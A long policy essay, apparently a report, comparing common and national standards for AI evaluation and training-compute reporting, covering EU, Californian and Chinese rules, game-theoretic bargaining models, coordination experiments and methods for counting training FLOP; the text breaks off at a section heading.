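# Common standards for AI evaluation and compute reporting, or national discretion

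## What would developers and states be sharing?

Common standards for AI evaluation and compute reporting are shared rules for testing what an AI model can do and for counting the computing power used to train it. Governments rely on both the test results and the compute counts to decide which models need scrutiny and what duties their developers have to the public. Developers and governments now test and count largely by their own rules, although several international groups are trying to align the methods. The alternative to a common standard is national discretion, under which each state is free to set its own tests, counting rules, thresholds and penalties.

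Suppose a developer plans a model that will take 3.0 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and wants to release it in the European Union, California and China.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10^25 operations. For a run this large, developers learn this during planning, before training starts. The notice gives the expected total to two significant figures and explains how the developer estimated it. EU law separately requires the developer to evaluate the model for systemic risks, roughly the large-scale harms that only the most capable models could cause.

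The State of California's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, it must publish, by the day of release, summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It does not have to publish the compute total.

Under China's national standard GB/T 45654, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the developer puts questions from a test bank to the model and samples the answers. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of 31 listed kinds of risk. The standard supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion.

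Developers could use some of the same tests for their European and Californian documentation, because both deal with severe harms. The Chinese pass rate mostly measures whether answers contain what the standard calls illegal and unhealthy information, so a European official worried about biological weapons would learn little from it.

### The basic terms

The European rules measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. California also counts integer operations. FLOP measures the amount of computation, not its speed. The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) mistakenly describes the EU measure as floating-point operations "per second", which is how engineers rate a chip.

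Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, training a language model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) took 370,000 hours of processor time. The Commission assumed that each processor ran at half its maximum rate of 989 trillion operations per second, which gives a total of about 6.5 × 10^23 operations (FLOP).

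An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, what it tends to do, or what a user can make it do. Usage varies, and the differences matter in a negotiation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of AI companies, uses the term more broadly to include measuring the organisations that run the models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together nine countries and the EU. Its *Best Practice* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which an evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester presents to a model.

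Testers who use the same questions can report different scores for the same model because their elicitation or their harness differs. Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's best performance, for example by rewording instructions the model has misread or by letting it reason for longer. NAAIMES warns that default settings can hide an ability the model has, and that too much tuning on the test's own questions can inflate the result. The harness is the software around the model during a test, which gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model that can run code and keep notes may finish a task it would fail without them.

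### Four layers

A rule about testing or counting can be common or national on four layers.

1. The unit and method of measurement: what counts as one operation, which operations go into the total, how a tester turns answers into a score.
2. The test procedure and report format: which tasks the model faces, with what harness and how much elicitation, and what the written report has to disclose.
3. The threshold: the level of compute or capability at which duties begin.
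4. The consequence: what follows for a developer above the threshold, such as a notification, a published report, an outside audit or a ban.

States can share the measurement and the procedure while each keeps its own threshold and consequences. The European and Californian rules already come close to this for compute. They use nearly the same unit, though their wording differs on which operations count, and California's threshold is ten times higher. A model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but falls below California's definition of a frontier model. Officials in both places could use the same figure and reach different conclusions about what the developer has to do.

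The best evidence of what developers and states would share on test procedure is the guidance that NAAIMES completed in July 2026. It covers choosing a test, eliciting performance, scoring answers and keeping logs. It sets no pass mark and does not cover how to interpret results. The EU, a member of the network, can fine a model's developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the guidance does not call for other members to adopt that penalty or the 10^25 threshold. Australia took up the text at once. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from its Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the guidance as help for evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses.

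This is weaker evidence than it could be, because the guidance covers automated tests built from existing question sets, where agreement is easiest. It excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, tests of AI agents that act over many steps, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. Those are the tests one would want for most catastrophic risks. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute.

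China is not a member, but Chinese experts also seem to separate procedure from threshold. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose two leads work in Beijing and Cambridge, calls for coordinated safety evaluations that yield comparable evidence, and it defines frontier AI by capability, without a compute threshold. The paper states that it represents no country's position, so it is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would sign.

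Two developers can run the same test and disclose very different things about it. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) found that inconsistent reporting often leaves readers unable to answer basic questions about a result, and they proposed a short common summary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, gives the example of a developer that publishes scores only for the version with safeguards switched on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody found a way around them. A common format could require developers to state which version they tested, and each government could still decide how much danger is too much.

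The layers depend on one another. The effect of a capability threshold depends on the test behind it. With a harder question bank, a model that met China's 90 per cent threshold might fail, even if the threshold stayed the same. Similarly, a common procedure that required more elicitation would put more models over every capability threshold that relied on it. A state that accepts the common procedure therefore gives up some control over which models cross its threshold. It can regain that control by moving the threshold, but how easily it can do so depends on its own law. The European Commission can adjust the EU's compute threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definition every year from 2027 but can only recommend a change to the legislature.

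Legal duties can also depend on evaluation standards that do not yet exist. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists evaluation with "standardised protocols" among the duties of developers whose models pose systemic risk. Yet in its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods and that its AI Office may have to work out a common approach.

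### From one rule to many

On each layer, states can choose a single shared rule, a separate rule for each jurisdiction, or something in between. Full harmonisation means that all states adopt the same rule. This is routine inside the EU, where European harmonised standards override national ones. No worldwide equivalent exists, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, that would write AI safety standards, monitor compliance and perhaps in time send auditors into data centres to run tests.

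Under mutual recognition, each state keeps its own rule but accepts another's test result or report without repeating the work. SB 53 contains a one-way form of this. California may designate a federal rule on incident reporting as equivalent if it is at least as strict as California's own, but the federal government need not accept anything in return. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rule complies with Californian law by doing so, and breaches Californian law if it fails to.

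The remaining option is national discretion. China's pass rate is an example, because Chinese agencies set it and it applies to a Chinese list of risks.

Governments can choose different options for different parts of the field. Two governments could use the same unit of compute and recognise each other's test reports, while each setting its own thresholds and fines. This kind of arrangement looks much more attainable than the inspectorate.

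### Who writes the rules, and how they come to bind

Formal standards bodies are the oldest source of common standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national member bodies and decide mainly by consensus. According to Kerry's Brookings Institution paper *Small Yards, Big Tents* (2024), their joint AI subcommittee had issued 17 standards and reports by March 2024, with 27 more in progress. The corresponding European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request.

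Government institutes have become a second source of methods, and probably the more active one for AI testing. The NAAIMES guidance openly builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers' associations write methods too. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, published a report on capability assessment in April 2025, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another proposal on how to report test results, cites it. Legislators mostly write the thresholds and the consequences, as in the EU and California.

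In China, developers and the state draft standards together. About forty organisations drafted GB/T 45654, including DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. By contrast, *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, an early call for international AI standards, complained that the leading laboratories were absent from the standards bodies.

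Most standards start out voluntary, and law is the most direct way to change that. When the EU's AI Office judges compliance, it may take into account whether a developer has followed a harmonised standard. Developers don't have to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but those that don't must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain in it how they incorporate national and international standards, and comply with what they have published. If a developer's framework promises to follow a particular ISO standard, following it becomes a legal duty for that developer.

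Buyers can enforce a standard through procurement and contracts without a new statute. A ministry can require every bidder to submit a test report that follows a named standard, and a bank can put the same requirement in its contract with a supplier. A developer that wants the sale then has to run the test. Trade rules also put some pressure on states. Kerry notes that the World Trade Organization treats differing national standards as possible barriers to trade and encourages countries to adopt international ones.

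Even a technical testing manual is worth competing to write, because a voluntary text can gain force in so many ways. NIST (2026) reported that the network's preliminary consensus reflected much of the work of NIST's own AI centre, and that the centre would keep advocating for US interests in the network as well as for good measurement science. In *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Ian Reynolds recommends setting international benchmarks partly because doing so would advance American interests.

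The hopeful view is that setting common standards for AI evaluation and compute reporting is a coordination problem, in which each party does better by matching the others than by acting alone. Whether that view is right depends on three questions. Can states and developers share rules without distributional conflict, meaning a fight over which rule to adopt because each candidate favours different parties? If they keep separate systems for now, how do those systems lead to disputes later, once every side has staff, laws and records built around its own method? And what has made coordination succeed or fail elsewhere?

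## Why do parties who all want a common standard fight over which one?

Two governments that would both take any common standard over none can still disagree for years over which one to adopt, because each prefers a different standard. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, separates this distributional conflict from two problems that people often confuse with it. The first is settling on the same standard when nobody minds which, and the second is keeping a promise that each side would gain by breaking. A single negotiation over AI testing and compute reporting could involve all three problems, and a solution to one may not help with another.

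### Three games

Suppose officials in two countries, A and B, want to read each other's reports on AI models. The numbers below are invented units of benefit per year, and nobody has measured the real ones. Each cell lists A's benefit first and B's second.

Suppose the only open question is whether reports should state training compute in FLOP or in units of 10^24 FLOP. This is pure coordination.

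| | B writes FLOP | B writes units of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes FLOP** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A writes units of 10^24** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

A mismatch hurts both countries, because officials have to convert every figure and will sometimes get it wrong. But neither country cares which standard they share, so a phone call is enough to keep them from choosing different ones.

Suppose two countries want to use the same test procedure, but each prefers its own because its testers and developers already know it. Game theorists call this kind of coordination problem the "battle of the sexes," after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go.

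| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's standard** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Countries A and B would both rather share either standard than use different ones. They still have a reason to fight over which one to share, because each benefits twice as much from sharing its own standard as from sharing the other's.

Once they settle on a standard, though, they need little outside enforcement. If both use A's standard, B gets 2 a year, but if B alone goes back to its own, it gets 1. B may resent the arrangement, but it has reason to keep to it without inspections. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no party gains by changing its own choice while the other's stays the same. In each table, both outcomes in which the parties use the same standard are Nash equilibria.

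A duty to disclose can work differently. Suppose A and B promise to tell each other about any dangerous abilities they find when testing their own developers' models. Each would like to learn about the other's models while keeping quiet about its own. That makes the promise a prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each do better by betraying the other.

| | B discloses | B hides |
|---|---|---|
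| **A discloses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hides** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B discloses, A gets 4 by hiding and 3 by disclosing. If B hides, A gets 1 by hiding and 0 by disclosing. So A does better by hiding, whatever B does. B reasons in the same way, so both hide and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both disclosing.

A compute-reporting standard enforces itself only against departures that hurt the developer who makes them. A developer that counted in a unit nobody else used would produce a report its regulator couldn't read. But a developer could use the agreed unit, leave out a fifth of the operations, and still submit a report that looked correct. The same problem affects tests, because a laboratory could follow the shared procedure to the letter while putting very little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities.

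Political scientists took up these distinctions in the 1980s. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, separated agreements that solve coordination problems from agreements that solve dilemmas like the one over disclosure. His examples of coordination included product standards and the conventions for radio and air traffic, and he classed the US–Soviet arms limitation talks and the International Coffee Agreement as responses to dilemmas. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to a habit of treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, and showed that coordination problems have very different properties.

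In *Global Communications and National Power*, Krasner (1991) examined broadcasting, the allocation of radio frequencies, telecommunications and satellite observation. He argued that states had mostly disagreed over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals where no party can do better without another doing worse. (Both matches in the second table lie on it.) He explained the outcomes by the states' interests and relative power.

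Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that it is a mistake to ask which of these games states are playing. There are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, so states first have to bargain over which version to adopt, and then most treaties give some party a reason to cheat. He allows a few exceptions that largely enforce themselves, such as air traffic guidelines. A shared test format looks close to these exceptions, but a duty to report the test results looks much more like the usual treaty, which some party has a reason to break.

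### How a deal that beats no deal can fail

Suppose A and B choose test procedures separately, neither knowing what the other will do. Besides the two matches, the second table has a third equilibrium, in which each country chooses at random with fixed odds. For A to be willing to randomise, its two options must be worth the same. If B adopts A's standard with probability q, that requires

4q + 1(1 − q) = 1q + 2(1 − q),

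which gives q = 1/4. B therefore sticks to its own standard three times in four, and by symmetry so does A. They match on A's standard with probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 and on B's with the same probability, so they match 3/8 of the time. Each can expect 1.75.

Even the worse of the two agreements is worth 2 to a country, so either country would have done better by giving in at the start. Such an equilibrium is usually taken to mean that each side is unsure what the other will do, not that officials toss weighted coins. Two governments that both want a common standard can therefore act sensibly and still each end up worse off than the loser of the argument would have been.

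One party can settle the dispute by going first. If A publicly commits to its own standard and B believes it, B will follow, because B gets 2 by following and 1 by refusing. Morrow (1994), in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation*, concludes that coordination problems always have a solution in which one party leads. But the leader gets 4, so both want to lead. Governments therefore have reason to care whose draft becomes the base text, as the US standards institute's draft did for the NAAIMES guidance on testing.

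A payment can also help. Compared with a mismatch, A's standard gives A a gain of 3 and B a gain of only 1. If A gives B 1 a year, each gains 2 and ends up with 3. The payment could be equipment for B's laboratories, or a concession on some other standard that B cares about more. It also makes the agreement easier to enforce. Fearon finds that between equally powerful states an even deal is easier to enforce than a lopsided one, because the party with the worse terms is most tempted to break them.

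B's payoff without a deal matters at least as much. Suppose B has a large home market for its own procedure, so that a mismatch is worth 2.5 to B instead of 1. A's standard, which is worth 2 to B, is now worse for B than no agreement, so B rejects it. B's standard is still worth 2 to A, compared with 1 for a mismatch, so A accepts it and B gets 4. To make its own standard acceptable to B again, A would have to pay B more than 0.5 a year.

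Fearon considers the state that loses less from having no agreement to be the more powerful one on that issue. When neither side knows how much the other stands to lose, a state can prove that it has less to lose by holding out. In his model of this situation, the states that suffer least from delay wait longest and get the terms they prefer, which he takes as support for Krasner. A government will therefore say it can manage without a common standard whether or not it can, so its negotiating partners learn little from the statement and more from how long it is prepared to wait.

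### A standard that lasts is harder to agree on

Much of the theory of cooperation holds that agreements work better when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats now has more to lose later. Fearon agrees that this helps enforcement but points out that it makes bargaining harder. If a standard will last for decades, the side that gets its preferred version will benefit for decades, so both sides have more reason to hold out.

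The payoffs from the second table show how this works. Suppose the common standard will matter for T years from today. A can accept B's standard now and collect 2 a year throughout. Or it can hold out for t years, getting 1 a year while the standards differ, in the hope that B gives way. Say B does so with probability p, and otherwise A gives way at the end of the wait. Compared with accepting at once, holding out gains A

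2p(T − t) − t.

By holding out, A loses 1 a year while it waits, for a chance at an extra 2 a year for the time that remains. If the wait is one year and A has an even chance of winning, its expected gain is 0 over two years and 8 over ten. Over ten years, A comes out ahead on average if its chance of winning is better than one in eighteen. B can make the same calculation, and while both wait, they lose a combined 4 a year.

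In Fearon's model, each state chooses how long to hold out for the better deal. In every equilibrium where they don't settle at once, the expected wait is how much more the better deal is worth each year, divided by the discount rate times the two states' combined yearly loss from not taking the worse deal. The discount rate measures how much less they value a benefit that comes a year later. In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth an extra 1 a year, each state loses 5 a year by waiting, and both discount the future at 10 per cent, so the average wait is one year.

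With these payoffs, the better deal is worth an extra 2 and each country loses only 1 by waiting, so at the same discount rate, and for a standard with no end date, the average wait is ten years. At 5 per cent it is twenty. Other equilibria of the same game are quicker, because one side may give in immediately. Still, the comparison suggests that governments should settle when a mismatch hurts them badly, even if they care a good deal about the terms, and that they may never settle when it is only a nuisance.

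Enforcement, by contrast, is easier when an agreement is meant to last longer. If, in the example from the disclosure table, A starts hiding results on the first day and B takes eighteen months to notice, A gains 1 a year until then. B then stops disclosing too, and A loses 2 a year for the rest of the agreement's planned term. A ends up 0.5 ahead if the agreement was to last two years, but 15.5 behind if it was to last ten. (With a known end date, A would also be tempted to cheat just before it, but Fearon attaches little practical importance to that feature of such models.) Faster detection makes cheating less attractive whatever the agreement's length.

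With these numbers, parties have no reason to hold out under a two-year term but gain from cheating, while a ten-year term removes the incentive to cheat and gives them a reason to hold out. This seems to favor short terms for agreements like a shared report format, which needs little enforcement, because an early review date lowers the stakes of losing the first round. A duty to disclose needs the longer term or much better monitoring. If switching later is expensive, however, a choice may bind parties for longer than the formal term.

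Fearon acknowledges that his result is limited because his model allows only two possible deals, while real negotiators can usually find something in between. In standard models where the parties know each other's interests and can propose any split, they agree at once, however much they value the future. When they have private information, only some equilibria have long delays. A test procedure is probably easier to split than many things, since negotiators could take the question set from A and the scoring rules from B, though the compromise may be a worse test than either original. Snidal had also considered the effect of a long future and expected the stability of coordination to outweigh the extra quarrelling over terms.

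The historical record fits Fearon's account. Several studies of economic and arms negotiations found that the parties worried far more about who would back down than about cheating. Putnam and Bayne, for example, found little sign that fear of broken promises had hindered the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. But Fearon points out that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a promise they expect to be unenforceable. They sign something vague, discuss how monitoring might work, or don't meet at all. Scholars who study serious negotiations are therefore looking at cases where enforcement already seemed manageable. If diplomats working on AI hardly mention cheating, they may trust each other, or they may have kept to subjects where cheating doesn't matter.

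### When nobody knows which standard is better

In the tables, A and B know what each standard is worth to them, but with AI tests they often won't. One procedure may be better at bringing out dangerous abilities, and A's testers may have evidence about this that B's testers lack. Both countries would gain by pooling what they know.

Morrow calls these the problems of distribution and information. His most important conclusion is that they interfere with each other, so states can design an arrangement that deals with one but not both.

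A small change to the second table shows why. Suppose the technically better procedure is worth an extra 1 a year to both countries if they adopt it, and A's testers discover that B's is better. A now gets 4 from its own procedure and 3 from B's. It still prefers its own, so it has a reason to praise that procedure whatever its testers found, and B has a reason to ignore the praise. If the better procedure were worth an extra 3, A would get 4 from its own and 5 from B's, and would admit that B's was better. A's advice is believable only if the better procedure is worth more than an extra 2 a year, the amount A would lose by accepting B's terms.

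Letting one country lead would settle which one gives way, but the leader would then choose without honest advice from the other. A panel of testers with no stake in either procedure could supply the evidence the leader lacks. Such testers may be hard to find, because people who know a test well have often helped write it.

When A's experts report in standards talks that A's procedure performs better, they may be right. The fact that A also gains from the procedure isn't evidence that they are wrong, but it does mean B needs more than their word, such as results it can reproduce.

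### What happens in experiments and in committees

If the parties prefer any common standard to none, they might settle on an obvious candidate, such as a draft they have all read. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often coordinate on whatever stands out, which game theorists now call a focal point. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested whether focal points still work when the parties' interests differ slightly.

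In one version, students imagined that they and a stranger were each choosing between two Chicago skyscrapers, the famous Sears Tower and the AT&T Building across the street. If both picked the same building, each would get an imaginary $100. Crawford and colleagues report that 90 per cent of 60 students chose the Sears Tower, so two students picked at random would match 82 per cent of the time. The researchers then changed the payoffs so that if both players chose the Sears Tower, one would get $110 and the other $100, and if both chose the AT&T Building, the amounts would be reversed. Of 99 students given these payoffs, only 60 per cent chose the Sears Tower.

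The researchers also had anonymous pairs choose X or Y for real money. When a match paid $5 to each player, 76 per cent chose X and the expected rate of matching was 64 per cent. When a match on X paid $5 to player 1 and $6 to player 2, and a match on Y paid the reverse, the expected rate fell to 46 per cent. Most players in each role picked the letter that paid them more.

Students may not try very hard for five dollars. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) checked this in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* with 288 students at the University of East Anglia, who each played once, choosing between the letters A and B. The table gives the chance that two players picked at random would match.

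| Payoffs for a match | Equal payoffs | Unequal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Low (£0.50 each, or £0.50 and £0.60) | 74.6% | 49.7% |
| Medium (£5 each, or £5 and £6) | 71.6% | 50.0% |
| High (£15 each, or £15 and £18) | 95.8% | 49.7% |

With higher stakes, players with equal payoffs almost always matched, but players with unequal payoffs matched no more or less often than before. The random equilibrium predicts a match rate of 49.6 per cent in the unequal games, which is very close to the observed rate, though coin-tossing would have given 50 per cent.

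van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, looked at the reasoning behind such choices. They had 142 students in Germany write messages to persuade a partner on their own side. With equal payoffs the students tended to begin from the label that stood out, and many asked what both sides ought to do. With unequal payoffs most began from the money and tried to guess whether the other side would go for its own larger share. The matching rates in the letter games were similar to those of the original study.

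I expect governments would likewise be less likely to settle on a draft text once they notice that it favours somebody. The experiments can't establish this, because the players were strangers who chose once and could not talk to the other side. Governments negotiate for years, make payments and know a lot about each other, so these results don't show how often they would fail to agree.

Engineers on standards committees are closer to that situation, because they can talk as much as they like. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's standards. Its committees debate drafts by email and at three meetings a year. A draft can go forward once the committee's chair judges that it has "rough consensus", meaning support from well over half of the active members. Academic and government researchers dominated the early IETF, but the private-sector share of participants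 rose from about 50 per cent in 1993 to over 80 per cent by 2001. Many of their employers had products that a new standard might help or hurt.

Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, asked whether conflicts of interest between firms had slowed the committees' work. Delays could also have grown because the technology became harder, so he needed a comparison. The committees also publish documents that they don't endorse as standards, such as experimental proposals and implementation advice. These go through the same review, but firms have much less reason to fight over them. Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts from 1993 to 2003 and used the unendorsed documents to estimate how long publication would have taken without a conflict of interest.

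In Simcoe's 2010 manuscript, standards took an average of 774 days and unendorsed documents took 595. Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation in a committee added 7.8 days to a standard, relative to unendorsed documents. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight months of extra delay for a typical standard.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared documents within the same committee, and rose to 12.3 when he allowed for the possibility that authors had moved contested drafts onto the unendorsed track. Private-sector participation is also only a proxy for conflict. But delays were worst for standards close to the user, such as those for applications, where firms were bringing out new products, which supports his explanation.

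Some delay is useful because drafts improve. In Simcoe's theory, delay becomes excessive only when members want different outcomes and the giver loses more from a concession than the receiver gains. (In the earlier example, A's payment of 1 worked because B received all of it.) Standards with authors from universities or non-profit organisations took about five months longer in the main estimate, again compared with unendorsed documents. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to trade, since they typically worked on one or two standards and couldn't offer a firm a favour elsewhere. Within single committees, the difference fell to about three months and was no longer statistically significant.

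None of this evidence measures how states behave. An IETF chair can declare rough consensus over a minority's objections, and firms had few rival bodies to turn to. A government that dislikes an international standard can reject it and write its own into law, which would tend to lengthen disputes. Governments can also trade concessions across many more subjects than a committee of engineers, which would tend to shorten disputes. Simcoe's data can't show which effect is larger. He also chose compatibility standards partly because they are self-enforcing, so his eight-month figure includes no time spent arguing over how to catch cheating.

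## How is training compute counted, and can the count be checked?

Governments can compare compute reports only if developers count the same operations, and they can rely on the reports only if someone can check the totals. The arithmetic is fairly simple. Developers can use either of two methods, which usually give results within a factor of two of each other. People disagree much more about which operations to count, and for a model near a legal threshold, the choice can determine whether the law applies.

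### Two methods

The architecture method starts from the model's design. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters, so a model with N parameters does about 2N operations. In training, the computer then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about another 4N. That makes 6N operations per token, and for D tokens of training text

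C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024, but it makes a convenient example because its figures are public. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the work of relating each token to the others, which grows with the length of the text. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report a more detailed calculation for Llama of 4.06 × 10^25 operations, so the short formula missed about 6 per cent. Most of Llama's training texts were around 8,000 tokens long. A model trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more would need the detailed calculation.

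The hardware method ignores the design and looks at the machines:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach, usually between 20 and 60 per cent for language models. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Assume 40 per cent utilisation and a run of 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds:

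16,384 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (6.05 × 10^6) ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two results are very close, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because the 40 per cent utilisation and the 70 days are plausible round numbers, not figures from Meta's records. At 20 per cent utilisation the same run would total 2.0 × 10^25, and at 60 per cent it would total 5.9 × 10^25. A regulator would need the developer's logs to know which figure is right.

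Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Some difference is natural because a hardware total covers nearly all the work the chips did, including work that a counting rule may exclude, while the formula covers only the training stages that people remember to enter.

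### Two runs near the line

A sparse model contains many sub-networks, which engineers call experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token. Suppose a developer trained a model of this size on 20 trillion tokens. (That number is hypothetical, not Mistral's own.)

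| Parameters in the formula | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Active only | 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| All | 6 × (1.05 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) | 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP |

The model is above both the European and the Californian thresholds if the formula includes all its parameters, but below both if it includes only the active ones. The lower figure is correct, because the chips carry out almost no operations for experts that a token is not routed to. The Commission's guidelines define the formula with the total parameter count, but only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A developer who overlooked that condition would overstate the model's training compute by a factor of 21.

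The hardware method would reveal the mistake, because at 40 per cent utilisation Meta's 16,384 chips would need about ten and a half days for 5.9 × 10^24 operations and more than seven months for 1.26 × 10^26. The idle parameters may store knowledge that makes the model more capable than its compute suggests. That would be a reason to regulate by some other measure, but a compute count should include only the operations performed.

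The other case is a hypothetical dense model whose pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from a large body of text, uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to have a different model write training examples, known as synthetic data, and 1 × 10^24 FLOP for post-training, the later stages that turn the raw model into something people can use.

| What the rule counts | Total | Above 10^25? |
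|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training and post-training | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training, post-training and synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

Heim and Koessler (2024) defended a narrower count in *Training Compute Thresholds*, which has the same main title as the later study, and recommended including only pre-training. They argued that the known statistical laws relating compute to performance describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent. They also considered fine-tuning impractical to measure, because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and other companies often do it too.

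The claim about size is now outdated. Post-training took about 20 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, according to the 2025 study, which Heim co-wrote. The study counts post-training, though it says it would probably have recommended something different a year earlier. It still leaves out most synthetic data, because a developer can reuse it to train other models, but it acknowledges that the preamble to the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data among the things to count.

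### What the European Commission counts

The Commission would put this run at 1.1 × 10^25 if the developer keeps its synthetic data private. For the systemic-risk threshold, it generally expects developers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. A developer that generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100. If it builds a model by merging the parameters of several others, it also has to count the compute used to train them.

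Developers may leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that the public can access;
- evaluations and other tests that do not improve the model;
- research and failed experiments that contribute only through what people learned from them;
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one, and of auxiliary models such as those that score answers;
- calculations that the computer repeats to save memory.

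If the developer in the example posted its synthetic data online, the exemption for public data would lower the total to 9 × 10^24, below the threshold, without changing the model. The Commission exempts this data because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text. That makes sense for data somebody else generated, but a developer knows which data it generated itself.

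Companies had wanted a broader exemption. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the draft, objected that only part of a synthetic dataset usually ends up in the final training text, and that isolating the compute used to generate that part is technically infeasible. The Commission partly avoids this problem by also counting discarded samples, so developers do not have to trace which ones were kept. It remains unclear how to divide the compute used to generate private data when several models are trained on it.

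Developers can use either method of calculation, but they must record their assumptions, and the true total must, in their best judgement, be within 30 per cent of the figure they report. For a reported figure of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, that allows a true total from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25. This margin is larger than the whole amount in dispute over synthetic data and post-training. However, a rule that leaves out post-training always lowers the total, while honest errors can go either way.

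Under a separate rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's legal duties for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission made the limit relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. It treats the one-third figure as a guide, not a strict test, and expects few modifications to reach it at present. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the rule applies only to outside companies, and further training by the original developer never creates a new model.

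A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model and stay under the limit, even though that much compute would put a new model over the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A company that doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, this limit is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the limit for a company that knows Llama's figure. For other models, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the European Commission treats a model that generates language, or images or video from text, as general-purpose.

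The guidelines are not legally binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* says the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Developers therefore have good reason to follow them.

### The dispute over loopholes

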